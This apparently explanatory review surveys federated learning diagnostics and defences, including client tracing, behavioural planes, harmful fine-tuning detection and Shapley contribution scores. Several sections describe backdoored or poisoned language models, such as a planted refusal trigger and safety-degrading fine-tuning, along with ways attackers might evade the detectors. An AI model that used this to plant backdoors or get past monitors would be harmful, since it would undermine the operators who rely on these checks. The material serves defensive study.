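FedDebug compares which neurons are active. In May 2026, Pérez-Corral and colleagues proposed a measure that compares which inputs a model treats as similar. It needs a probe set but no labels. They used 128 images from the same source as the clients' data.

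For each pair of images, the method counts the neurons in a layer that are active for one image but not for the other. If $H$ neurons differ out of $n$, the pair's *affinity* is

$$K = 1 - \frac{H}{n}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons. In the global model, one image activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates only neuron 1. The activations differ in one of the four neurons, so the images' affinity is 0.75. After local training, the first image activates neurons 1 and 2 in a client's model, and the second activates neurons 3 and 4. The affinity is now 0, so two images with similar activations in the global model have completely different activations in the client's. Reordering the client's neurons would not change this result, whereas FedDebug's overlap depends on matching each neuron with its counterpart.

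The distance $d$ between a client's layer and the global model's layer is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in affinity over all pairs. The method then combines the layers, with the first counting most:

$$D = d_1 + e^{-d_1} d_2 + e^{-(d_1+d_2)} d_3 + \dots$$

The reasoning is that if two models group the images differently in an early layer, comparing their later layers reveals little. But this can reduce the weight of later layers drastically. If every pair's affinity changes by 0.05 in the first layer, $d_1$ is about 6.4 for 128 images, and only about 0.2% of the second layer's distance is counted. A fault that mainly affects later layers could then be almost invisible. Wrong labels might have this effect, because the images themselves look normal.

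Finally, the server computes each client's *robust z-score*, which is its distance $D$ minus the median distance, divided by the median absolute deviation. If the median is 2 and the deviation is 0.1, a client with $D = 3$ scores 10. If the other clients' distances vary more, so that the deviation is 0.5, the same client scores only 2.

In the experiment described earlier, where one of ten clients had altered images, that client's score was consistently much higher than the others', and its distance did not stabilize as theirs did. The result was the same with a larger network trained on photographs. Pérez-Corral and colleagues did not propose a cut-off score for flagging a client.

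These results are good for the kind of fault tested, but they cover only moderate label skew and changes to the images. None of the clients was an attacker, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues leave that case to future work. An attacker who knew the probe images could try to train a harmful model that still groups those images normally.

### Tracing text back to clients

Federations that work with language models often start from a model already trained on a large amount of general text, and the clients only *fine-tune* it on their own data. Many clients train just a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and send those to the server.

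FedDebug and TraceFL cannot be applied directly to language models, according to their designers. A classifier chooses one answer from a fixed list, while a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Many tokens also come from what the model knew before any client trained it. The amount of computation is another obstacle. The designers estimate that tracing every neuron for a 100-token reply, with five clients and a billion-parameter model, would take at least 500 billion calculations.

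*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) adapts TraceFL's approach. For each token in a reply, it calculates what selected layers would output if they used each client's parameters instead of the global model's. It multiplies these outputs by their influence on the token, then adds up each client's scores over the whole reply. To save time, it examines only two kinds of layer in the model's last few blocks, where task-specific knowledge tends to be concentrated.

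Gill and colleagues tested ProToken on a fault whose source they knew. They had two of six clients train the model to refuse any request containing a trigger phrase. When the global model gave the refusal, ProToken had to identify one of those two clients. Its accuracy averaged 98.6% across four small models and four subjects, including medicine and finance. Individual results ranged from 40% to 100%, and accuracy was lower in the first round or two, before the model had properly learned the trigger. With 55 clients, 25 of them with the trigger, accuracy was 92% on one model and 95% on another.

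Guessing would have succeeded a third of the time with six clients and about 45% of the time with 55. In another experiment, Gill and colleagues traced replies using one layer at a time. Accuracy averaged 66% when they weighted by influence and 36% when they did not. Weighting by influence is evidently essential, since accuracy without it was barely better than guessing. Gill and colleagues nevertheless call the lower figure a meaningful signal.

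The planted refusal is also unusually easy to trace, because no other client trained the model to produce it. Most useful knowledge in a medical model will come from several hospitals and from the model's original training. ProToken's results do not show whether it can divide the credit for an ordinary reply.

### Detecting harmful fine-tuning

A client can also make a language model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmful replies. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Safe-FedLLM* with ten clients and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When two of the ten trained on harmful data, the global model's score from an automated safety judge fell from 75.8% to 20.8%.

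Tao and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a client's LoRA update whether the client trained on harmful data. It looks only at changes in the model's first block. The server gives less weight to clients that the probe finds suspicious. With three harmful clients out of ten, the safety scores in one of the tests were:

| Method | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 14.8% |
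| Trimmed mean | 11.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6% |
| Probe, using each client's final update | 66.0% |
| Probe, using every training step | 76.4% |
| Probe, using a separate "shadow" adapter | 77.1% |

The older robust rules barely helped, while the probe restored most or all of the lost safety. However, the probe was trained on labelled harmful and harmless updates made from the same datasets as the simulated attacks, though from different conversations. An operator would not normally know in advance what harmful data a client will use. The probe also requires clients to start their adapters from the same random values used in its training, and it may work poorly on a different model.

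The method's precision fell as training went on and the global model changed. Two versions of the method therefore stop updating the clients' weights after round 20 of 100, so a client that behaved well until then could turn harmful without losing influence. The shadow adapter avoids the loss of precision because it stays separate from the global model, but each client has to train it, which doubled the memory required. A dishonest client could also train its shadow adapter on harmless data.

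*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs no labelled attacks. The server examines only how each client changes the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. It compares these changes with the latest ones from every client that has taken part so far, using medians and median absolute deviations. It then checks whether the round's clients form one group or two, and if there are two, it keeps the group that deviates less.

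Li and colleagues tested the method with 200 clients, up to 40% of which trained on random tokens in place of the correct ones. It beat six other methods on three types of language model, including when the clients' data were non-IID. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. In one non-IID test, the method scored 1,287, compared with 1,580 for the best alternative.

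Both scores are very poor for a language model. Li and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the experiments do not show that the method would work when fine-tuning a capable model. Random tokens are also a crude form of attack, and the study excluded attackers who imitate the normalisation changes of honest clients.

### Finding out who used protected documents

A client can follow the training rules and still train on data it has no right to use. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) considers a publisher that hides a watermark in its documents, such as a slight preference for certain words or a few invented facts. A model fine-tuned on the documents picks up the watermark, and the publisher wants to know which clients trained on them.

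Testing each client's model separately for the watermark wrongly flagged between 57% and 71% of the innocent clients, because every client started from a global model that had already absorbed the watermark in earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the global model's watermark score from the client's. Suppose the global model scores 5, an innocent client's model 5.3 and a guilty client's 9. A test with a threshold of 4 would flag both clients, but the differences are 0.3 for the innocent client and 4 for the guilty one. The method combines these differences over several rounds.

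With ten clients, three of them responsible for the fault, the method found all three after five rounds and flagged no others. FLDetector, described earlier, looks for inconsistent updates and found none of the three because they were training normally. Label skew made the task harder. At an alpha of 0.1, the new method found 67% of the responsible clients and still flagged no others, but at 0.05 it wrongly flagged 11% of the clients that weren't responsible.

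FedAttr is designed to work with secure aggregation, where the server can see only sums of updates. It estimates a client's update by comparing sums for groups that include the client with sums for groups that do not. In the main experiment, which had ten clients, the server requested 100 such sums per round. Ten suitable sums are enough to calculate every client's update exactly, so a server that can make this many requests could undo the protection that secure aggregation is meant to provide.

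## How do Federated Behavioural Planes follow a client through training?

FedDebug and TraceFL examine one round or one answer at a time. *Federated Behavioural Planes*, which Fenoglio and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, are two maps on which an operator can follow each client over many rounds. One map shows which mistakes a client's model makes, and the other shows what would change its decisions. The server runs every client's model on examples that the server holds, and uses the results to place the client on the maps. VADAF also draws clients as dots, but it places them by their parameters.

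The same measurements feed an automatic defence, *Federated Behavioural Shields*, which sets each client's weight in the average.

### Local pull and periodic correction

Fenoglio and colleagues write the two forces on a client, local training and the server's averaging, as an equation for its behaviour, $b_k$:

$$\frac{db_k}{dt} = g_k\,(1-\delta_T) + (b_{\text{global}} - b_k)\,\delta_T$$

Here $g_k$ is the pull of the client's own data, and $b_{\text{global}}$ is the behaviour of the averaged model. The term $\delta_T$ is zero during local training and pulses each time the server averages the models, which moves the client to the averaged model.

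Hospital A from the first section, where patients stay 10 days on average, received global models of 4, 4.6 and 4.9 days and trained them to 7, 7.3 and 7.45. The server receives the hospital's model only after local training, so a map would show the hospital at the three trained values, approaching 7.6. Hospital C would appear at 4, 4.3 and 4.45, approaching 4.6. Both hospitals' positions stabilise, but they stay three days apart. An operator should therefore expect honest clients to stop moving on the map, but not necessarily to end up in the same place.

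The equation is a description and makes no predictions by itself. Solving it would require strong assumptions about the clients' data, so Fenoglio and colleagues measure the behaviour instead.

### The error plane

The first map, the *error plane*, takes four steps:

1. The server runs a client's model on its own labelled examples.
2. It subtracts the right answer from the model's answer for each example. The list of differences is the client's *error vector*.
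3. It reduces each vector to two numbers with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.
4. It places the centre of the map where a model without errors would be.

Suppose the server has records of six patients, none of whom returned to hospital after an operation. Three clients' models predict whether each patient will return, and an error of 1 is a false alarm.

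| | Patients 1 and 2 | Patients 3 and 4 | Patients 5 and 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 67% |
| Client B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 67% |
| Client C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 67% |

Clients A, B and C have the same accuracy, so an accuracy chart would not distinguish them. On the error plane, A and C share a point and B lies elsewhere. All three are about 1.41 from the centre because they make the same number of mistakes.

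The operator owns these examples and can look up the ones that separate the clients. If patients 5 and 6 are children, B's model does poorly on children. The map does not show whether B has never treated a child or has mislabelled its children's records.

### Counterfactual explanations

Two models can also make the same mistakes for different reasons. A *counterfactual explanation* of a prediction is the smallest change to the input that would give a different prediction. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, it is the closest $x'$ with a different answer:

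$$\arg\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

For example, a patient might be 60 years old and use four medicines. Client A's model predicts a return to hospital for anyone aged 65 or over, while client B's model predicts it for anyone who uses six medicines or more. Both models predict that this patient will not return, so their errors are identical. The counterfactual for A's model is the same patient at 65, and for B's model it is the same patient with six medicines.

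Searching for the closest such input for every example and client would take a lot of computing. Each client therefore trains a second network, a *counterfactual generator*, together with its main model and sends both to the server. In the experiments with images, the generator changed the network's internal features rather than the pixels. This hides details of the images, but people also can't understand the counterfactuals by looking at them.

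Fenoglio and colleagues first checked whether adding the counterfactual generator made the main model worse. On three tabular datasets, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.7 points. At least 99.9% of the counterfactuals on each dataset received the intended new label. For a network with about 12 million parameters, a small generator increased the number of parameters each client sends by 1.8%.

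### The counterfactual plane

To build the *counterfactual plane*, the server produces counterfactuals for all its examples with each client's model. It then compares every pair of clients by the *Wasserstein distance* between their sets of counterfactuals, which is the least average movement that would turn one set into the other.

Suppose the server has two examples and the counterfactuals differ only in age. Client A's are at 65 and 67, client B's at 66 and 68, and an attacker's at 85 and 87. The distance from A to B is 1, from A to the attacker 20, and from B to the attacker 19. Each client then has a list of its distances to everyone, including itself:

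- Client A: 0, 1, 20
- Client B: 1, 0, 19
- Attacker: 20, 19, 0

A method called *t-SNE*, which tries to keep close neighbours together, turns these lists into positions on a flat map.

The lists have one entry per client, so they can be compared between rounds only if the same clients take part. If another client replaced B in the next round, the second number in each list would measure something else. The plane therefore suits a group of hospitals that join every round, but it does not suit phones.

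The positions should reflect the clients' data, because a generator learns from the examples it trains on. Fenoglio and colleagues tested this by letting clients adapt the generator for 25 passes over their own data. The counterfactuals moved closer to the client's own data when clients were non-IID, by up to 70% on an artificial dataset, but hardly changed when clients were IID.

Some clients adapted much less than others, and one whose data lay close to the boundary between the two classes barely moved. The experiments with the defence also used only two passes per round, so the clients' data probably affected their models less there than in this test.

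### Reading the trajectories

A client's positions over successive rounds form its *trajectory*. Fenoglio and colleagues also plot the previous round's global model, so that an operator can compare a client's movement with the server's. In their examples, different attacks leave different paths:

- **Inverted gradient.** The attacker takes the latest change in the global model and sends back the reverse. On the digit data, its dot moved in the opposite direction to the server's in every round, on both planes.
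- **Crafted noise.** The attacker adds random noise to the model it received. On breast cancer records, its dot wandered around the server's path on the error plane.
- **Label flipping.** The attacker trains on reversed labels. On diabetes records, its dot moved steadily away from the honest clients towards an end point of its own.

Honest clients form groups on the counterfactual plane. For the artificial dataset, Fenoglio and colleagues cut the space of possible examples into slices and gave each client one slice. They then divided one client's data among three clients and another's between two. Clients with similar data formed clusters, and clients with neighbouring slices appeared next to each other.

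The error plane made the attacker easy to see, but it did not show these clusters, because all the honest clients moved in the same direction. An operator who knows which honest clients resemble one another could invite fewer clients with duplicate data, or train a separate model for each cluster.

These patterns come from a few example runs in which the researchers knew who the attacker was and what it was doing. They did not test whether anyone could identify attacks from unmarked maps, and such a test went badly for FACDVis. A client that trains on unusual but correct data might also move toward a different end point, much like one with reversed labels.

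### How the Shields set the weights

Federated Behavioural Shields gives each client a score on each plane. The error score depends on the client's distance from the centre of the error plane, $\lVert e_k \rVert$. The counterfactual score depends on its average distance to all $K$ clients, where $l_{ki}$ is the distance to client $i$:

$$s_k^{\text{error}} = 1 - \min(\lVert e_k \rVert, 1) \qquad s_k^{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i l_{ki}}$$

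The server multiplies the two scores and divides by the total over all clients, so that the weights add up to one. It uses these weights in place of the number of training examples. With the distances from the example above and some invented errors, the calculation looks like this:

| | Client A | Client B | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average counterfactual distance | 7 | 6.67 | 13 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.077 |
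| Distance from centre of error plane | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Error score | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Product of scores | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.008 |
| Final weight | 50% | 46% | 3% |

The counterfactual score alone would have left the attacker with 21% of the weight. Unlike the error score, it can't reduce a client's weight to zero, because a distant attacker also increases every other client's average distance. If four honest clients have identical counterfactuals and one attacker's are different, the attacker keeps 1/17 of the weight, or about 6%, however far away they are.

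The cap of 1 in the error score is strict because a model that is completely wrong about a single example already has an error vector of length 1, and the formula doesn't adjust for the number of examples. Whether a client gets a positive score therefore depends on how much of its error vector the two-dimensional map keeps.

Honest clients can have a bad round, so the server averages each client's score over a window, set to 30 rounds in the main experiments. It excludes a client whose score falls almost to zero within the window. Averaging makes the defence steadier but slower. If a client behaves well and scores 20% for 30 rounds, then starts an attack and scores 3%, its average is still about 14% after ten rounds of attacking.

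Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, the Shields do not require the operator to guess how many clients are bad.

### What the experiments found

Fenoglio and colleagues tested the defence on two medical datasets and two reduced image datasets of 10,000 images each, small-MNIST (coloured digits) and small-CIFAR-10 (photographs). They made the data non-IID by grouping similar examples and dividing the groups among about five clients, so the split has no Dirichlet alpha. In the attacks, 20% of the clients were malicious. The server held 89 labelled examples for the breast cancer data and 250 for each of the other datasets, and training ran for up to 200 rounds.

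The table gives the average accuracy over five conditions: no attack, the three attacks above, and *inverted loss*, in which the attacker trains its model to make as many errors as possible. RFA is a robust rule that uses the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models.

| Rule | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 91.9% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 90.3% |
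| Median | 92.6% | 67.3% | 66.1% | 93.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 93.4% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 94.7% |
| RFA | 93.5% | 67.5% | 71.8% | 94.1% |
| Shields, error score only | 95.0% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 95.5% |
| Shields, counterfactual score only | 95.3% | 72.2% | 80.1% | 96.5% |
| Shields, both scores | 95.8% | 72.4% | 77.4% | 96.3% |

The Shields had the best average on every dataset. Under label flipping, their largest advantage over the median was 10 points, on the digits (74.6% against 64.2%). Varying the strength of the crafted noise hardly affected their accuracy, which rose slightly with the strongest noise, probably because badly damaged models are easier to recognise.

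Fenoglio and colleagues also report an advantage of up to 16 points over the median when nobody attacks. In the detailed results for the digits, the version that uses only counterfactuals scored 84.2% against the median's 68.8%, a difference of 15.4 points. But the full method scored 81.0%, which is 12.2 points ahead of the median.

Most of that gap arises because the median handles uneven data badly. Plain averaging, with no defence, scored 79.6% on the same task. Without an attack, the full method scored 0.1 to 1 point below plain averaging on the other three datasets. That is a small loss in exchange for protection, and much smaller than the loss from using the median or Krum on the digits.

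When attackers inverted the gradient, the trimmed mean scored higher on the digits, with 77.7% against 74.6%. It also scored higher on the breast cancer records and the photographs, but by only 0.2 and 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs.

### An attacker that gains weight

The Shields also had a weakness late in training against the inverted-gradient attack. On the photographs, they gave this attacker more weight as the global model converged.

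In the three-hospital example, suppose the global model has just risen from 5.05 to 5.125 days. An attacker that reverses this change returns 5.05, which is 0.075 days from the global model. Hospital A trains honestly and returns about 7.56, more than two days away. The attack reverses the last change, so it becomes almost invisible when the changes become small.

The attacker also does little damage at that point, because it returns nearly the same model it received. It can still slow down the final improvements. Because the server averages scores over 30 rounds, the attacker could also build up good scores and then switch to a more harmful attack.

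The accuracy figures would show little of this, because Fenoglio and colleagues took them from the round when the clients' average loss was lowest. Any damage in later rounds would be left out.

### When errors point to honest clients

Earlier defences often judged clients by their performance on the server's data. Fenoglio and colleagues found this unreliable with non-IID clients, because some honest clients also performed badly throughout training. Under label flipping on the breast cancer records, the error score alone gave an accuracy of 91.4%, slightly below the median's 92.0%. Using both scores together gave 94.2%.

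Adding the error score to the counterfactual score raised the average on the two medical datasets by 0.5 and 0.2 points, but lowered it by 2.7 points on the digits and 0.2 points on the photographs. When nobody attacked, the counterfactual score alone did better on all four datasets, probably because the error score penalised honest clients for having unusual data.

Long local training causes a similar problem. In a test of the two attacks that tamper with training data, accuracy first rose with the number of passes per round, because the attackers' models became easier to distinguish. It then fell because honest clients' models had also become specialised, and the server relied on the few clients whose models were most alike.

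### The clean server dataset

Both planes need examples on the server, and the error plane also needs correct labels for them. Fenoglio and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation. In a test on the diabetes data, 250 examples worked about as well as larger sets, and most hospitals could label that many. It is harder to choose examples that represent every client.

In the breast cancer experiment, the server had 89 examples, more than the 77 that the average client trained on. The dataset covers only 569 patients. If each client trained on 80% of its data and kept the rest for validation, the five clients held about 481 patients and the server held the remainder. That leaves no patients for a separate test set, so the server may have weighted the clients using the same examples that were later used to measure accuracy.

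In one experiment with the photographs, Fenoglio and colleagues removed one honest client's kind of data from the server's set and had another client send crafted noise. The honest client's scores overlapped with those of the other honest clients throughout training and stayed clearly apart from the attacker's.

The result is encouraging, but Fenoglio and colleagues call it preliminary. They tested one dataset and one rather crude attack, and they reported scores but not how well the finished model worked for the missing client. They argue that such a client will still produce counterfactuals similar to everyone else's. Yet the counterfactual plane is supposed to separate clients with different data, and the score falls the further a client is from the others.

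Suppose four hospitals treat adults, a fifth treats children, and none of them is attacking. The adult hospitals' counterfactuals are at a distance of 1 from one another and 3 from those of the children's hospital. The average distance is 1.2 for each adult hospital and 2.4 for the children's hospital, whose weight falls from an equal share of 20% to 11%. If the server's examples are all adults, the children's hospital will also have larger errors. If it is 0.7 from the centre of the error plane and the adult hospitals are 0.2 from it, the children's hospital's weight falls to 4.5%.

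Artificial examples could replace real ones, as in SafeFL, the method by Dou and colleagues. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual generator could produce these examples for the planes. As with SafeFL, the examples would help the children's hospital only if they included patients like its own.

### Small federations and flat maps

The accuracy results come from federations of about five to ten clients. Fenoglio and colleagues also measured computing time with up to 200 clients and found that the Shields added about a minute per round to plain averaging, while Krum added more than 15 minutes. They did not show that the maps remain readable or the scores accurate with that many clients. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 10 in a federation of five clients to 19,900 in one of 200.

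The planes also require the server to run each client's model separately, so they do not work with secure aggregation. Fenoglio and colleagues say their method could be combined with encryption or with noise that clients add themselves, but they leave studying the effects to later work.

PCA loses information when it reduces hundreds of measurements to two numbers, so clients that differ in a direction the map leaves out can look alike. Suppose a client has errors in three independent directions, with sizes of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2. Its full distance from zero error is 1.3, but if the map keeps only the first two directions, its distance on the map is 0.5.

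This affects the client's weight as well as the picture, because the error score uses the distance on the map. The client in the example gets an error score of 0.5, but would get zero if the score used the full distance. An attacker whose errors all lay in the missing directions would appear at the centre of the map, where a perfect model would be.

The counterfactual score uses distances calculated before the t-SNE step, so distortions in the t-SNE map do not change the weights. However, the paper's estimate of the computation required includes only two dimensions per counterfactual, which suggests that the server compresses the counterfactuals before comparing them.

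Distances on the counterfactual plane can mislead an operator who reads it by eye. The plane is drawn with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together and can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups, although Fenoglio and colleagues say it preserves the distances between clients. A client that appears twice as far away as another is not necessarily twice as different, so the operator should check the original distances before acting on an apparent outlier.

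### Work since 2024

Most follow-up work comes from researchers who helped design the planes, and it develops other ways of comparing clients. Independent comparisons of the Shields with newer defences are hard to find.

In *FLUX* (2025), Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues turned to training a separate model for each group of similar clients. Each client summarises its own data by passing the examples through a shared network and calculating averages and spreads, overall and for each class. The server groups the clients by these summaries and needs no examples of its own. A children's hospital could then share a model with similar hospitals, or have its own, instead of being given less weight in an average dominated by adults' data.

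The paper also explains why simpler measurements can put clients in the wrong group. Two clients can have the same average loss but very different errors, a problem the error plane addresses. Comparing parameters can also fail, because two networks can produce the same outputs even when their parameters are arranged differently.

On chest X-rays, FLUX scored 78.6 for clients that had no labels and had not taken part in training, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best other method scored 64.0. However, FLUX does not replace a defence against malicious clients, because clients compute the summaries themselves and the experiments covered honest clients whose data differed.

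A trajectory is hard to interpret if a client's data change during training. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) presents FEROMA, a method that follows kinds of data instead of named clients. Every round, each client sends a summary of its current data, with random noise added for privacy. The server compares each summary with those from the previous round and builds the client's next starting model mainly from the models trained on similar data.

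The weight of an earlier model falls exponentially with the distance between the summaries. If two earlier summaries are at distances of 0.1 and 2, the model with the closer summary gets about 87% of the weight. A hospital that switches from adult to child patients can therefore receive a model trained on children elsewhere, even though its own history helps little.

On digit data that changed at different rates and in different ways, FEROMA averaged 90.7%, compared with 76.6% for the best of ten other methods, which did not include the Shields. FEROMA is less useful than the planes for investigating a particular client because it is designed to ignore which client a summary came from.

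When a client's dot is far from the others, the operator also can't tell from the planes what its model has learned differently. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci track how much each input feature contributes to the model's performance at each client. A change in that contribution over time can then point to a particular feature, such as a blood test that a hospital has started to record in different units.

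*Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes interpretability in federated learning as relatively underexplored. It proposes models that first predict concepts people understand, such as visible signs on an X-ray, and then use them to make a diagnosis. Each concept has its own module, which the server averages over the clients that have labels for that concept. The paper suggests that future work could check whether clients agree on each concept. An operator could then find that a hospital differs from the others only in how it labels fluid in the lungs, and ask its staff about that.

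Under the most recent proposal, the server would no longer receive the client models that the planes depend on. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), clients trained as usual but sent only their models' outputs on random inputs. The server then trained the shared model to imitate those outputs. On handwritten digits, this reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for federated averaging, while clients sent about a ninth as much data.

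Under this arrangement, the server has no client models to run on its own examples, so it could not build either plane as described above. It could still compare clients' outputs if they all used the same random inputs, but these have no right answers, so the comparison would show differences but not errors. The experiments used mostly IID data and included no attackers. The paper lists malicious participants among the problems still to be studied, and cites the work on behavioural planes there.

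## Can each client's contribution be measured?

Behavioural planes show an operator how clients differ, but not how much each one improves the global model. The operator may need to know this to pay clients, to choose which ones to invite, or to justify keeping one that looks odd. Measuring contribution matters most when the clients are companies. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together.

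A *contribution score* is meant to measure how much a client improved the global model as a whole, unlike TraceFL's scores, which are for single answers. Most contribution scores start from a *value function*, $v(S)$, which gives the value of the model that a group $S$ of clients would produce. The value is usually the model's accuracy on a labelled test set that the server holds.

### Leave-one-out

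The simplest score is *leave-one-out*. It compares the model from all clients, $N$, with the model from all clients except $k$:

$$\text{LOO}_k = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\})$$

Suppose clients A and B hold identical data, and client C holds different data. Training on A's data, B's data or both makes the model 30 percentage points more accurate than a baseline. Training on C's data alone adds 10 points, and combining it with A's, B's or both adds 40.

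Without A, the model still gains 40 points because B supplies the same data, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Without C, the gain falls to 30, so C scores 10. The three scores add up to 10, although the model gains 40 points with all three clients. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) criticizes leave-one-out more generally for overlooking how clients' datasets interact.

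### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, divides the whole gain among the clients. If clients join one at a time and each gets credit for the improvement when it joins, a client's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 10 |
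| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The usual formula gives the same result by going through groups instead of orders. For $n$ clients, it is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the clients in $S$ join before $k$. A joins first in a third of the orders and adds 30. In another sixth, only C joins before A, and A again adds 30. In the remaining half, B joins before A, and A adds nothing. The total is 30/3 + 30/6 = 15.

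### What is each score good for?

Leave-one-out measures what would happen if one client left and the others stayed. If A asks to leave, its score of 0 correctly predicts that accuracy will not change. But an operator who saw two scores of 0 and removed both clients would lose 30 of the 40 points.

The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a reward, because it splits the credit between A and B for the data they both hold. It does not predict what happens when a client leaves, and it can be a poor guide to choosing clients. If the operator can keep only two, A and B have the highest Shapley values, but together they give 30 points. Either of the other pairs gives 40, so picking a pair at random would do better on average.

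Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, studied the same problem for individual training examples. They showed that choosing examples by Shapley value may be no better than choosing them at random unless the value function meets certain conditions.

### Why exact calculation is impractical

In the original method, the clients would have to train a separate model for every possible group of clients. Each additional client doubles the number of groups, because it can be either in or out of each one. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. With a hundred clients, the number has 31 digits.

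*Per-round reconstruction* avoids the extra training. The server keeps each round's updates and estimates the model a group of clients would have produced by averaging only that group's updates. It scores the clients each round and adds up the scores. This requires access to individual updates. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that under secure aggregation the server can test only a few groups, a problem the next section covers.

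Reconstruction also measures something slightly different. In the first round of the three-hospital example, updates of +3, +1 and 0, weighted by 100, 300 and 600 patients, moved the model from 4 to 4.6 days, which is 0.6 below the correct average of 5.2. Without Hospital C, the result would be 4 + (100 × 3 + 300 × 1)/400 = 5.5 days, which is 0.3 too high. If a model's value is its closeness to 5.2, Hospital C's leave-one-out score for the round is −0.3, although its records are correct.

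If Hospital C had stayed out of training, the model would have settled at 7 days, which is 1.8 days off. Hospital C's per-round score does become positive later, at +0.3 in the second round and +0.9 in each round once the model has settled. An operator who looked only at the first round would have concluded that the largest hospital was harmful.

### GTG-Shapley: testing fewer groups

Reconstruction still leaves the server with a huge number of models to test. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, found that testing took about 98.5% of the time in an earlier reconstruction method. Their own method reduces the number of tests:

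1. The server compares the global model before and after the round. If it has hardly changed in value, every client scores zero for that round.
2. Otherwise, the server draws some of the possible orders of joining. It rotates the clients at the front, because those that join first tend to show the largest gains.
3. It adds the clients in each order one at a time and tests the rebuilt model. Once a partial group does about as well as the full group, it stops testing, and the remaining clients get zero for that order.
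4. It averages each client's gains over the orders.

In the example with duplicate data, if the order is C, A, B, the server can stop after A because the gain has already reached 40 points. But stopping early can hide changes in accuracy. If the next client would lower accuracy by 10 points and the one after it would restore them, the server records zero for both.

Skipping whole rounds carries a similar risk. Once the hospitals' model has settled at 5.2 days, it no longer improves, so the server would skip the rounds in which leaving out Hospital C would do the most damage.

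Liu and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with ten clients, few enough that they could still calculate exact Shapley values. When all clients had similar data, it was 7.4 times as fast as the next fastest method. It was at least as accurate as the others in all five settings, with errors below 0.01 in four. The error was higher in the fifth, where clients specialised in different digits. That setting is the most like a federation with a children's hospital.

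### Owen sampling

*Owen sampling* replaces orders with random groups. Each of the other clients is in the group with probability $q$, and $e_k(q)$ is the average gain when client $k$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that gain over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_k = \int_0^1 e_k(q)\,dq$$

In the example, A adds 30 points only if B is absent, which happens with probability $1-q$. A's average gain is therefore $30(1-q)$, and the integral is 15. C always adds 10, so its integral is 10.

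In practice the server tries only a few values of $q$. If it used 0.5 and 1, A's gains would be 15 and 0, which average 7.5, half the correct figure. Ten evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 1 would give an average of 13.5. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2025) used two values in its main experiments, so clients with duplicate data may have scored too low.

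The experiments had 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and used the scores to choose clients and set their weights. Every method had the same number of tests per round. The paper highlights gains in final accuracy of up to 23%, but Owen sampling never led the best alternative by more than 1.8 points. It was ahead in 28 of 30 settings.

GTG-Shapley did worse than plain random orders in 29 of those 30 settings, which was less expected. It may need more tests than this budget allowed. The experiment measured how useful the scores were for training, not how close they came to exact Shapley values.

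### Do the scores depend on the aggregation rule?

A client's score can depend on the rule the server uses to combine the models, even if the client's data stay the same. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) tested this with eight rules and more than 20,000 training runs in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*. With three clients, some clients' shares of the reward differed between rules by as much as half the total.

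Some of that difference is legitimate, because Krum uses only one client's update per round and the others contribute nothing to that round's model. But differences of up to 30% of the total also appeared between plain averaging and other rules. Geimer and colleagues judged fairness by the size of each client's dataset. When the clients had almost equal amounts of data, equal payments came closer to that standard than any of the calculated scores did.

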